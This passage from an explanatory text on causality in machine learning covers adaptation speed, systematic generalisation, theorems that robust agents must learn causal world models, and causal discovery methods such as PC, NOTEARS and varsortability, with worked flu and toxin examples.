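Bengio and colleagues noted that the advantage would be smaller if P(B | A) changed instead. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found that the reverse model can even adapt faster in that case. They argue that counting parameters is not enough to predict adaptation speed, because the usual guarantees for gradient descent do not depend on the count. A better guide is how far the parameters have to move, measured by the squared distance between their old and new values. When the cause changes, this distance is at least N times as large for the reverse model. When an intervention sets the effect regardless of its cause, either model may have the shorter distance.

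The flu example shows both outcomes. The table gives the sum of squared changes in log-odds, which is proportional to Le Priol and colleagues' distance when each variable has two values.

| Change | Causal model: P(flu), P(fever given flu) | Reverse model: P(fever), P(flu given fever) |
|---|---|---|
| Flu falls from 20% of patients to 2% | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Faulty thermometers show a fever in half of all patients at random | 6.7 | 7.9 |
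| A drug leaves 2% of patients with a fever, whether or not they have flu | 30.7 | 14.1 |

In the last row, the causal model's probability of fever given flu has to fall from 80% to 2%, a very large change in log-odds. All three of the reverse model's numbers have to change, but each by less.

Le Priol and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations with 20 values per variable. When they drew the original distributions uniformly at random, the causal model adapted faster after changes to the cause, and the reverse model adapted faster after changes to the effect. The causal model's advantage was larger than the reverse model's, so it was still faster on average when both kinds of change were equally common. When they used sparser distributions, the causal model was only slightly faster after changes to the cause, and neither model was consistently faster after changes to the effect. Fast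 adaptation is therefore a reason to prefer a causal model mainly where shifts tend to affect causes, as a change of season does in the flu example.

### Systematic generalisation without a causal graph

People who know what "skip" and "twice" mean can follow "skip twice" the first time they hear it. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) taught this skill to a transformer, the standard type of network for language, without building in any rules or causal structure.

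The network trained on a long series of small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each task, it was given a few instructions with their correct outputs and then had to carry out a new instruction made from the same words. Because the grammar changed every time, memorising word meanings from earlier tasks didn't help. To do well, the network had to work out the meanings from the examples and combine them.

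Lake and Baroni then gave 25 people and the network the same test. It included 14 example instructions in an invented language, each shown with the sequence of coloured circles it stood for, and ten new instructions to interpret. People answered 80.7% correctly, and the most systematic of ten trained networks averaged 82.4%. When the correct sequence was longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%.

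The choice of training tasks mattered greatly. In one comparison, the instruction the network had to answer in each training task repeated one of the examples, so the network could succeed by copying. This network was far worse at predicting how people would answer the test.

The approach also had error rates below 1% on two existing benchmarks. In one, the training data contain a single example of the word "jump", and the test uses it in longer commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". These results cover new words and new combinations of words, but not new sentence structures.

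An explicit causal graph is therefore unnecessary for at least some systematic generalisation. But Lake and Baroni did supply structure through training tasks that rewarded recombination. By contrast, Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo-2 models on data in which subject area and grammatical pattern always matched, and accuracy fell sharply when the test separated them. Both results suggest that a network learns to treat two things as separate when its training data vary them independently.

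Large language models may get some of this variation from ordinary text, which uses the same words in a huge number of combinations. It is hard to measure how systematic they are, because a combination that looks new to a researcher may already be in the training data. Gupta, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI*, argued that the large models of the time could not predict physical interactions well enough to control robots, and blamed their reliance on correlations. Far more capable models have since replaced GPT-4 and the others they discussed, so those weaknesses are poor evidence about what training on large data sets can achieve. Gupta and colleagues also accept that a predictive model can be causal. They point out that recordings that label the actions taken are much scarcer than ordinary video, which is true whatever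 model is used.

Language tests do not show whether a network can predict the effects of interventions. In Lake and Baroni's tasks, the grammar and the instruction determine the correct output, so no confounder can mislead the network. An unrecorded confounder, such as exercise in the earlier survey of weight and heart disease, could still mislead a network that recombined words perfectly.

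## Whether an agent that generalises must have learned a causal model

Lake and Baroni's network handled new combinations of words without a built-in causal graph. But a network can acquire causal knowledge during training, so their result doesn't settle whether an agent could generalise widely without any. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that generalises widely, in the sense of making near-optimal decisions under a very large set of shifts, must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

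### The decision task and the theorems

The agent sees some or none of the variables in its environment and makes a single decision. It then receives a utility, a score that depends on the decision and the environment. The decision must not affect any variable that influences the utility. Classification meets this condition because predicting a label does not change the image. The best policy, or rule for choosing decisions, must also differ between some environments, since otherwise the agent would not need to adapt.

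The shifts are local interventions, written do(V = f(V)), which change a variable in a way that does not depend on any other variable. Examples are fixing its value, adding a constant to it, and swapping yes and no. The theorems also cover mixtures, which apply each of several local interventions with a given probability. Local interventions are well defined for any causal graph, so Richens and Everitt can use them without assuming the structure they want to recover.

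The agent receives a description of each shift and has to respond without retraining. Its regret is the utility it loses compared with the best policy for the shifted environment:

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

Richens and Everitt prove three results:

1. If the regret is zero under every mixture of local interventions, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that affect the utility, including variables the agent never sees.
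2. If the regret is at most δ, the policies determine an approximate model. For small δ, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing.
3. Conversely, a causal model is enough to work out the best policy after any change to the mechanisms, and for any other utility that depends on the same variables. An approximate model gives a policy with low regret.

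The first two results hold for almost all environments. They fail, for example, when one variable changes only the spread of another and the utility depends only on the second variable's average, because the link between the two variables then never affects which decision is best.

### Finding where the best decision changes

The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the intuition by working backwards from the utility. To control the utility despite disturbances, an agent has to account for how the utility's direct causes affect it, then for how other variables affect those causes, and so on.

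The proof turns this into a procedure for extracting the model. In the earlier flu example, 20% of patients have flu, 80% of those with flu have a fever, and 10% of the others do. Suppose an agent has to guess whether the next patient will have a fever, without seeing the patient, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An analyst who knows the scoring rule but none of these percentages can recover them from an optimal agent's guesses:

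1. **Nobody has flu.** The agent guesses "no fever". The analyst now mixes this shift, with probability q, with one in which everybody has a fever. As q falls, the guess changes to "fever" at q = 5/9. If p is the fever rate without flu, the two guesses are equally good when pq + (1 − q) = 1/2, so p = 1 − 1/(2q) = 10%.
2. **Everybody has flu.** The agent guesses "fever". Mixed with a shift in which nobody has a fever, the guess changes at q = 0.625, so the fever rate with flu is 1/(2q) = 80%. Since the two rates differ, flu must affect fever.
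3. **Flu is left alone.** Mixed with universal fever, the guess changes at q = 0.658, which gives an overall fever rate of 24%. The share of patients with flu is therefore (24 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 20%.

Passive records of flu and fever would have been consistent with flu causing fever or fever causing flu. The agent's guesses show which causes which because they depend on what happens when an intervention changes whether someone has flu.

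If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, its guess in the first step could change at any q between 0.53 and 0.58. The inferred fever rate could then be anything from 5% to 14%. If flu raised the fever rate only from 10% to 13%, the analyst could not be sure that it had any effect.

### What the premise demands

The theorems require low regret under interventions on every variable that affects the utility, including unrecorded ones. An agent may need no causal knowledge to handle a narrower range of shifts. Suppose only the share of patients with flu changes, and it stays below 40%. Fewer than 38% of patients then have a fever, so an agent that always guesses "no fever" has zero regret, and its guesses reveal nothing about flu. Richens and Everitt expect agents robust to a smaller set of shifts to reveal part of the causal model, but how much depends on the set.

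Good performance in one new environment is therefore weak evidence of causal knowledge. In the 16 tabular tasks described earlier, the best models used every available feature, which is consistent with the theorems.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received a particular treatment. To make good decisions there without retraining, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases affect symptoms. They argue that assuming a known shift does not weaken the theorem, because an agent that makes good decisions without a description of the shift could do the same when given one, by ignoring it.

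This is logically correct, but few uninformed agents could meet the regret bound. An agent that guessed without seeing the patient or knowing the shift would be wrong every time either when everybody had a fever or when nobody did. Some agents can infer the shift from observations, as Ceriscioli and Mohan's planner for the delivery rover does, but they may make serious mistakes first.

The theorems also limit what training can achieve. If a learner has only passive records of a disease and a symptom, and these records fit either causal direction, no algorithm can guarantee low regret under interventions on both variables unless it makes further assumptions. Unlabelled data from the new environment could help, because if an intervention on the disease changes how common the symptom is, the disease must affect the symptom. The limit applies to any learning method, whereas earlier work on transportability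 covers analysts who rely only on a causal diagram.

### Decisions that affect the environment

A self-driving car that changes lanes alters the traffic around it, so its decision affects the variables that determine its utility. The original theorems exclude such cases. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that an agent that can adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model in these cases too. They also extend the result to sequences of decisions in environments that the agent can only partly observe.

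*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* sets out an algorithm for extracting the causal model. The algorithm requires optimal policies, the utility function and prior knowledge of the part of the graph immediately around the decision. It does not recover the mechanisms of variables that the decision affects directly. For the car, it would recover how lane occupancy affects the flow of traffic, but not how a lane change affects which lanes are occupied.

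### Agents that pursue many goals

An agent can also generalise to new goals in an environment that stays the same. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that move between a finite number of states. The agent always sees the current state, and the probability P of moving from one state to another after a given action never changes. A goal consists of one or more alternative sequences of subgoals, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

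The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose pushing a door opens it 80% of the time. If n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the agent's choices determine this probability to within 6 percentage points. Raising δ to 0.5 widens the bound to only 8 points, but if n = 2, the bound is 57 points even for a perfect agent. Rare events are also hard to recover. For a transition with a probability of 0.1%, the error with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 could be 0.5 points, five times the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about that transition.

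The proof again relies on finding the point at which a choice changes. The analyst lets the agent succeed either by pressing button A and then having the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or by pressing button B and having it open more than k times. The agent's choice shows which outcome is more likely. As k increases, an optimal agent switches from B to A at k = 80.

Agents that pursue only immediate results do not need such a model. To have the best chance of opening a door on the first try, an agent needs to know only that pushing works more often than pulling, not how often either works. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about any single transition probability.

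They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents violated the theorem's premise because they failed completely on some goals at every depth. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. Good average performance may therefore be enough to recover these probabilities in practice, at least in an environment this small.

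However, a model of transitions is not always a full causal model. Suppose each state records whether a patient has flu and whether they have a fever. A table of probabilities for tomorrow's state, given today's state and the chosen treatment, would usually be consistent both with tomorrow's flu causing tomorrow's fever and with the reverse. An agent could use the table to plan for any goal, but not to predict what would happen if faulty thermometers or a new drug changed the fever readings. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

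### Randomised agents and hidden states

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions that the agent never acts at random and always sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that randomised agents must also contain a model if their failure rate is below one half. The argument does not work at one half, because an agent that always chose between the two buttons by tossing a coin would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices would give no information about the environment.

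Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. For example, the analyst can ask the agent to choose between having the door open r times in a row and having it fail to open on a single attempt. If the door opens with a probability of 80%, an optimal agent prefers seven openings in a row (21%) to one failure (20%), but prefers one failure to eight openings in a row (17%). From these two choices alone, the analyst can tell that the probability is between 79.7% and 81.2%.

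The result for hidden states is less informative than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. An agent could achieve such a goal without being able to tell that it had. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying transitions.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires low regret only on average over a set of test goals. For fully observed environments, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

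c₁/√n + c₂δ̄ + terms of order 1/n

where δ̄ is the average regret as a share of the best possible success rate, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Deeper goals shrink the first term but not the second, so a persistent average regret limits how accurate a model this theorem guarantees. When some of the state is hidden, different underlying dynamics can produce the same observations. Nayebi therefore proves something weaker: the agent's memory must distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different predictions on the tests.

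Nayebi also shows that the recovered model can be used to predict the effects of actions, but generally not to answer counterfactual questions about individual cases. Suppose half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug might make no difference to anyone, or it might cure those who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent the rest from recovering. Both possibilities give the same recovery rates, so we can't tell from the rates, or from an agent's skill at achieving goals, whether a particular patient recovered because of the drug.

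### Whether the agent uses the model

These proofs all show that an analyst could calculate a causal model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent represents the model internally or uses it to choose actions. A table listing the best guess about fever for every possible shift would contain enough information to recover the causal model, but looking up an answer in it would involve no causal reasoning. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its model, for instance to plan.

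The table only partly avoids the theorem's conclusion, because whoever compiled it needed the same information. But the format of that information matters for predicting how an agent will behave outside the theorem's assumptions. An agent that stores separate answers may have no way to apply them to a new kind of question.

Evidence from the board game Othello shows that learning a model and using it for new tasks are separate issues. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 study by Li and colleagues, in which a network trained to predict legal moves developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers edited that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, which suggests that the network used its model for the task it had learned. But *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when models trained on Othello adapted to new tasks,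 they tended to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by the board itself.

### A model that predicts orbits without using Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on simulated orbits, giving it the positions of planets and their sun at regular intervals. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet, but its predictions were poor. The researchers looked for a formula that fitted these predictions and found a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the data they used.

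In this case, much more knowledge could be recovered from the model's predictions than the model used. Anyone with accurate enough predictions of a planet's position could calculate its acceleration, and from many such accelerations work out how gravity depends on distance. The model did not apply this information to the new task.

A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), suggests why. It reports that a transformer that sees a long series of past positions learns to fit an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler did. A Newtonian model appeared only when the transformer saw just the last two positions. For a short time step h, the next position is approximately

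x(t + h) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − h) + h² × acceleration

Two positions are too few to determine an ellipse from geometry alone, so a model given only two has to compute the acceleration. With more positions, it can predict the orbit without computing the acceleration.

The experiment does not contradict the theorems, because a model trained only to predict orbits does not meet their premises. The new solar systems in the experiment had different planets and starting positions but the same law of gravity, and fitting an ellipse works for all of them. That method would fail if the sun lost half its mass partway through an orbit. The experiment shows that a model can predict accurately, even in new environments, without transferring to related tasks. But the transformers it tested were trained only on simulated positions, so the result does not show how a model also trained on physics textbooks would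 do.

### The debate on scaling and causal confusion

In 2022, AI safety researchers debated online whether training larger models on more passively collected data would stop them from mistaking correlation for causation. Leading systems at the time included GPT-3, a language model, and DALL-E 2, an image generator.

The sceptics gave the example of somebody who wears shorts and buys ice cream on sunny days, where the data do not record the weather. Suppose this person buys ice cream on 80% of sunny days and 10% of other days, and wears shorts on 90% of sunny days and 10% of other days. In a city where 80% of days are sunny, they buy ice cream on 78% of the days they wear shorts. In a city where 20% of days are sunny, they do so on 58%. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both cities, with no labels to tell the cities apart, would predict 73%, which is wrong in both, and more data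 of the same kind would not correct the error.

The error is larger if the model has to choose an action. If the person were persuaded to wear shorts every day in the cloudier city, they would still buy ice cream on 24% of days. The sceptics expected such errors to matter most when people made decisions using models trained to predict.

Others replied that a large network could infer the weather or the city from other details in the data. The sceptics answered that, without labelled environments or interventions, the data could not establish that the network had inferred the right hidden variable. Another reply was that causal explanations compress data better than separate correlations, so larger models would tend to learn them. That may be true with enough varied data, but the model in Puli and colleagues' simulation memorised the exceptions to its shortcut instead of learning the stable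 feature.

The most persuasive reply was that text contains much explicit causal knowledge. People learn most of their science by reading rather than running experiments, and a language model could do the same. Its training data are passive in that the model did not choose them, but they include reports of experiments that people carried out.

The participants also disagreed about fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of data. The sceptics warned that it might just replace old spurious correlations with new ones. Others expected a modest amount of practice at acting in the world to correct the remaining errors. Developers have since made much greater use of training by trial and error, which provides some of the interaction the sceptics said was missing. Some of the evidence is now dated, such as DALL-E 2's trouble drawing a green stop sign in a field of red flowers. Even at the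 time, one participant pointed out that the model's training had rarely required it to tell such similar descriptions apart.

Richens and Everitt's theorems do not settle this debate, because they do not show whether scaling can produce a model that handles every shift. That depends partly on what the training data contain. A language model that has read about the trials of hormone replacement therapy could avoid the mistake researchers once made by relying on observational data. That reading would not help it with an unrecorded confounder in a new hospital's records.

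## Why causal structure is hard to learn when the variables are known

An agent that needs a causal model often has only passive data to learn it from. Causal discovery is the task of inferring a causal graph from data. In its easiest version, the data are a table whose columns are already the right variables, such as flu and fever. Even then, several graphs usually fit the data equally well, however many rows the table has.

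### One table, two causal directions

The patients at the winter clinic in the earlier flu example divide as follows:

| | Fever | No fever | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 16% | 4% | 20% |
| No flu | 8% | 72% | 80% |
| Total | 24% | 76% | 100% |

The earlier model, in which flu causes fever, reproduces all four cells exactly. So does a model in which fever causes flu, if 24% of patients have a fever, two thirds of those with a fever have flu, and about 5% of the others do. But the two models predict different effects for a drug that removes everybody's fever. Under the first model, 20% of patients would still have flu, compared with about 5% under the second.

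*CDFM* (Qiao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) states that for any joint distribution of two variables, there is a valid structural causal model in each direction, with noise that is independent of the cause. Choosing between the directions therefore requires more variables, further assumptions or an experiment.

### Chains, forks and colliders

A third variable sometimes reveals the direction. If A and C are each linked to B but not to each other, there are three possible arrangements:

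- Chain: A → B → C, or the same in reverse
- Fork: A ← B → C
- Collider: A → B ← C

In a chain or a fork, A and C are usually correlated but become independent once B is known. In the earlier toxin example, exposure affects illness, which affects the blood test. Once we know how ill a patient is, knowing their exposure does not help us predict the blood test.

A collider has the opposite pattern. Suppose 20% of people have flu and, independently, 10% have food poisoning. Suppose also that each illness always causes a fever and nothing else does. Then 28% of people have a fever, and 71% of those have flu. But among people with both a fever and food poisoning, only 20% have flu, because the food poisoning already accounts for the fever. The two illnesses are independent in the whole population but dependent among people with a fever.

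Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences. This happens exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not linked. The 25 possible graphs on three variables fall into 11 equivalence classes. The two chains and the fork above form one class, and the collider is alone in its class. The six graphs that link all three pairs also form a class, because none of them implies any independence.

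### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* sorts causal questions into three layers: seeing, doing and imagining. The first two were compared earlier. Imagining covers individual cases, such as whether a particular patient who died without a drug would have lived with it.

Under the causal hierarchy theorem, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the next layer unanswered for almost every causal model. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also proves that there are no exceptions between seeing and doing, so passive data alone never determine the effects of every intervention.

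The first of these works gives an example in which 74% of patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet 25% of all patients would have survived if everybody had taken it, and 40% if nobody had. Some patients had a natural resistance to the disease, which made them more likely both to receive the drug and to survive.

*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much more information is needed to predict the effects of interventions, even after unlimited passive data. For one family of models with n yes-or-no variables, this extra information grows in proportion to n², as does the number of pairs of variables.

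The theorem means that we can learn about causes from passive data only by making assumptions. Methods of causal discovery differ mainly in which assumptions they add.

### Testing for independence

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, relies on two main assumptions. The first is that there are no hidden confounders. The second is faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data follows from the graph rather than from a numerical coincidence.

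Suppose exposure to a toxin and age both affect an illness, and the illness affects a blood test. With enough data on the four variables, the algorithm would work as follows:

1. **Link every pair.** Four variables make six links.
2. **Remove links between independent variables.** Exposure and age are independent, so that link goes. The algorithm then repeats the tests while holding one other variable fixed. Given illness, the blood test is independent of both exposure and age, so those two links go as well. Three remain, all of them to illness.
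3. **Find the colliders.** Exposure and age were independent without holding illness fixed, so illness must be a collider between them. Both arrows point to illness.
4. **Orient the remaining links where possible.** If the blood test affected illness, illness would also be a collider between exposure and the blood test. But those two became independent only when illness was fixed, which rules this out. The arrow must point from illness to the blood test.

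Here the algorithm recovers the whole graph. Without age, it would find that exposure and the blood test are independent given illness. Two chains and a fork all fit that finding, so the algorithm could not determine the direction of either link. Kori and Russo note that, in general, these assumptions identify a graph only up to Markov equivalence.

### Scoring graphs

Another approach gives each graph a score for how well it fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. A common choice is

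score = log-likelihood − (k/2) ln n

where k is the number of parameters and n is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, an additional parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by about 3.5 to be worth including. Most such scores give Markov-equivalent graphs the same value, so they do not break the tie either.

The number of possible graphs is also a problem, because it rises from 25 for three variables to about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten. A computer that scored a billion graphs per second would take about 130 years to score all the ten-variable graphs. Some methods avoid scoring every graph, but finding the best one is NP-hard. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, reported that exact methods could handle only a few dozen variables, while approximate methods could handle thousands. Many approximate methods are greedy, meaning that at each step they change the one link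 that improves the score most, so they can miss the best graph.

### Restricting functions and noise

Some methods choose between the two causal directions by assuming that an effect is a function of its cause plus independent noise. Suppose X is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and Y is X plus independent noise that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Whatever X is, Y has two equally likely values that differ by 1. But X is certain if Y is 1 or 4, and has two possible values if Y is 2 or 3. X therefore cannot be a function of Y plus independent noise, so only the direction from X to Y fits the assumption.

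In practice, a program fits a regression in each direction and checks which one leaves errors that are independent of the input. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) summarises when this kind of assumption identifies the graph. The graph can be identified if the effects are linear and the noise is not Gaussian, which is an idea behind the LiNGAM method. It can also be identified if the effects are strictly nonlinear, whatever the noise distribution.

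Linear effects with Gaussian noise are the difficult case. In the toxin example, illness was exposure plus noise of variance 4. If everything is Gaussian, exposure also equals half of illness plus independent noise of variance 2, so the data fit both causal directions. Knowing that all the noise terms have the same variance would identify the correct direction, but whether the variances are equal depends on the units of measurement.

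### Continuous optimisation

Zheng and colleagues replaced the search over graphs with an optimisation problem like those used to train neural networks. Their method, NOTEARS, puts all possible effects into a matrix W, where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the effect of variable i on variable j. It then solves

minimise over W: (1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ Σ|wᵢⱼ|

subject to: h(W) = tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0

Here X is the table of data and d is the number of variables. The first term is the squared error from predicting each variable from its causes, and the second favours graphs with few links. W ∘ W squares every entry of W, exp is the matrix exponential, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

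The constraint rules out loops. The matrix exponential is a sum of powers, and the diagonal of the k-th power measures the loops of length k, so h is zero only if there are none. With two variables, where a is the effect of the first on the second and b the effect of the second on the first,

h = 2 cosh(ab) − 2

The value of h is zero only if a or b is zero. It is about 1.09 when both are 1, and about 0.01 when a is 1 and b is 0.1. Because h changes smoothly, an optimiser can follow its gradient towards a graph without loops. NOTEARS repeatedly minimises the error plus a penalty on h, raising the penalty until h is almost zero. It then deletes the weakest effects. The method may stop at a solution that is not the best overall.

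Unlike the usual scores, squared error can favour one of two equivalent graphs. In the toxin example, the graph from exposure to illness has a total squared error of 4 + 4 = 8 (the variance of exposure plus the error in predicting illness), and the reverse graph has 8 + 2 = 10. The first total is lower, so the method chooses the correct graph. But recording exposure in units a tenth as large raises its variance to 400. The totals are then 404 and 208, so the method chooses the reverse graph.

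### Hidden causes and cancelling effects

The PC algorithm would wrongly keep a link between weight and heart disease if it were run on the earlier survey that left out exercise. A related algorithm, FCI, allows for hidden common causes but leaves more of the graph undetermined. *FoundCause* (2026) introduces a neural network trained on simulated data to infer graphs that may include hidden causes.

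*Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) compares how well different methods trace a fault in a physical system to its source when the source is recorded and when it is hidden. When the source was among the recorded variables, two existing methods scored 100% and 90%. When the researchers hid it, those scores fell by 50 and 21 percentage points, while the score of the researchers' own method fell by 2 points, to 87%. Hiding the source also made the task harder, because the correct answer became the full set of variables that the source directly affected, up to seven of them. In cases with several such variables, the new method scored only 63%.

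Faithfulness can also fail. Suppose a drug raises blood pressure directly by one unit per dose, but also slows the heart, which lowers blood pressure by one unit. Dose and blood pressure are then uncorrelated, so the PC algorithm removes the link between them. Because of this error, it also treats heart rate as a collider, with blood pressure affecting heart rate instead of the reverse.

Reisach and colleagues note that exact cancellation is unlikely if the strengths of the effects are independent of one another, but that faithfulness cannot be tested. Near-cancellation is more likely and almost as harmful. If the effect through the heart is −0.95 instead of −1, and every variable has noise of variance 1, the correlation between dose and blood pressure is about 0.036. Detecting it 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level takes about 6,000 patients.

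Some systems are designed to make causal effects cancel out. A thermostat that works well removes most of the correlation between the weather and the indoor temperature, even though the weather affects the indoor temperature.

### No universal test of conditional independence

Even with faithful data and no hidden causes, the PC algorithm depends on tests of whether X and Y are independent given Z. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no such test works for all continuous data. If a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time under every distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, it also detects any given real dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

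Testing whether X and Y are independent given Z is hard when Z is continuous. If Z is a yes-or-no variable, we can test for independence separately in each group. But if Z is a person's exact age, no two people share a value, so a test has to compare people of similar ages. X and Y might both change so much over small differences in age that they appear related among these people, even though they are independent at every exact age.

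A test therefore needs an assumption about how X and Y depend on Z. Shah and Peters propose a test that makes this assumption easier to judge. The test predicts X from Z and Y from Z with any suitable regression method, multiplies the two errors for each example, and checks whether the average product is close to zero. The false alarm rate stays near the chosen level if both regressions are accurate enough, which holds if the mean squared error of each in estimating the conditional mean shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. However, the test misses dependences that leave the prediction errors uncorrelated. For example, if Y were the square of X, and X were symmetric around zero at every value of Z, the average product would be close to zero.

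Invariant causal prediction, which looks only for the direct causes of one target, relies on tests of the same kind.

### Simulated benchmarks that reveal the causal order

Because the true graph is rarely known for real data, researchers mostly test causal discovery on simulations. Reisach and colleagues found that in common simulations, the variances of the variables reveal the causal order. Each effect combines variation from its causes with its own noise, so variance tends to grow along a causal chain. For example, if the first of three variables has variance 1, and each later one is 1.5 times the previous one plus independent noise with variance 1, their variances are 1, 3.25 and 8.31.

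They define varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, which followed the usual design. They also wrote a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. On 50-variable graphs, this method performed as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, which is similar to NOTEARS.

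When the researchers rescaled every variable to have the same variance, NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances did far worse. Rescaling does not change correlations, so it leaves some clues to the causal direction. In the chain above, the correlation between neighbours still rises from 0.83 to 0.94 along the causal direction.

Real data may not contain this pattern. In a well-known dataset on 11 signalling proteins, varsortability was 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, and neither NOTEARS nor GOLEM had a consistent advantage.

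In *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023) dispute part of this explanation. They construct a three-variable example in which the variances reveal the causal order perfectly but minimising squared error still gives the wrong graph. They also argue that rescaling hurts these methods because it makes the noise variances very unequal. In one typical setting with 50 variables, the largest noise variance became about 2,000 times the smallest, although the methods' guarantee requires the noise variances to be nearly equal.

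Another of their tests used a version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise variances. Varsortability was 0.97, but the method's graphs contained about 120 errors on average, compared with 50 for a graph with no links and fewer than two for the PC algorithm. High varsortability is therefore not enough for success. Still, both explanations imply that how well NOTEARS did on raw simulated data depended on the scale of the variables, which is often arbitrary in real data.

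Newer methods train a neural network on many simulated causal models, then apply it to new data without further training. Qiao and colleagues report that theirs outperforms traditional algorithms. Such a network still depends on assumptions, which now come from the choice of simulations. If the test data come from a simulator similar to the one used for training, a high score may partly reflect that similarity. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested traditional and pretrained methods on 1,200 causal models, including random graphs, everyday processes and scientific formulas. The rankings changed substantially across kinds of model, and no method was best on all of them.

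### What experiments add

An experiment can distinguish between Markov-equivalent graphs. Suppose we randomise X and leave Y alone. If X and Y remain dependent whatever other variables we hold fixed, X directly affects Y. If not, either Y directly affects X or neither directly affects the other, and observational data can show which.

Randomising one variable at a time takes up to n − 1 experiments for n variables. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, prove that about log₂(n) + 1 are enough if each can randomise many variables independently, and that some graphs require that many. For eight variables, numbered 0 to 7, the four experiments could be:

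| Experiment | Variables to randomise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 4 | None |

The variables are numbered in binary, and each of the first three experiments corresponds to one digit. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables there is an experiment that randomises one and not the other. For example, variables 5 (101) and 7 (111) differ only in the middle digit, and experiment 2 randomises 7 but not 5. If randomising one variable in a pair shows no effect on the other, the passive experiment shows whether there is a link in the other direction. Ten experiments are enough for 1,000 variables, compared with 999 if each randomises a single variable.

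The result assumes that there are no hidden common causes, feedback loops or selection bias, that the data are faithful to the graph, and that each experiment is large enough to reveal every independence without error. It also assumes that half the variables can be randomised at once. If each experiment can randomise only 4 of 64 variables, the worst case rises from 7 experiments to 31. Some variables, such as age, cannot be randomised at all.

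### Results on systems with known answers

Gene experiments can provide interventions on a large scale. One benchmark, built from experiments that disturb genes in single cells, has 622 variables. But for systems this complex, the true graph is at best partly known, so it is hard to measure how much of the graph a method has recovered.

In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two machines to avoid this problem. One is a tunnel with fans and pressure sensors, and the other has a light source, two rotating polarisers and light sensors. A computer can set many of the variables, and the researchers established the causal graph from physics and randomised experiments.

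One method used passive data from the light tunnel, and another used data with interventions. Both recovered the strong, linear effects of the light source on the sensors, but did poorly on weak effects and on the nonlinear effects of the polariser angles. A third method, for time series, did about as well as random guessing on the wind tunnel, although the data matched the conditions it was designed for.

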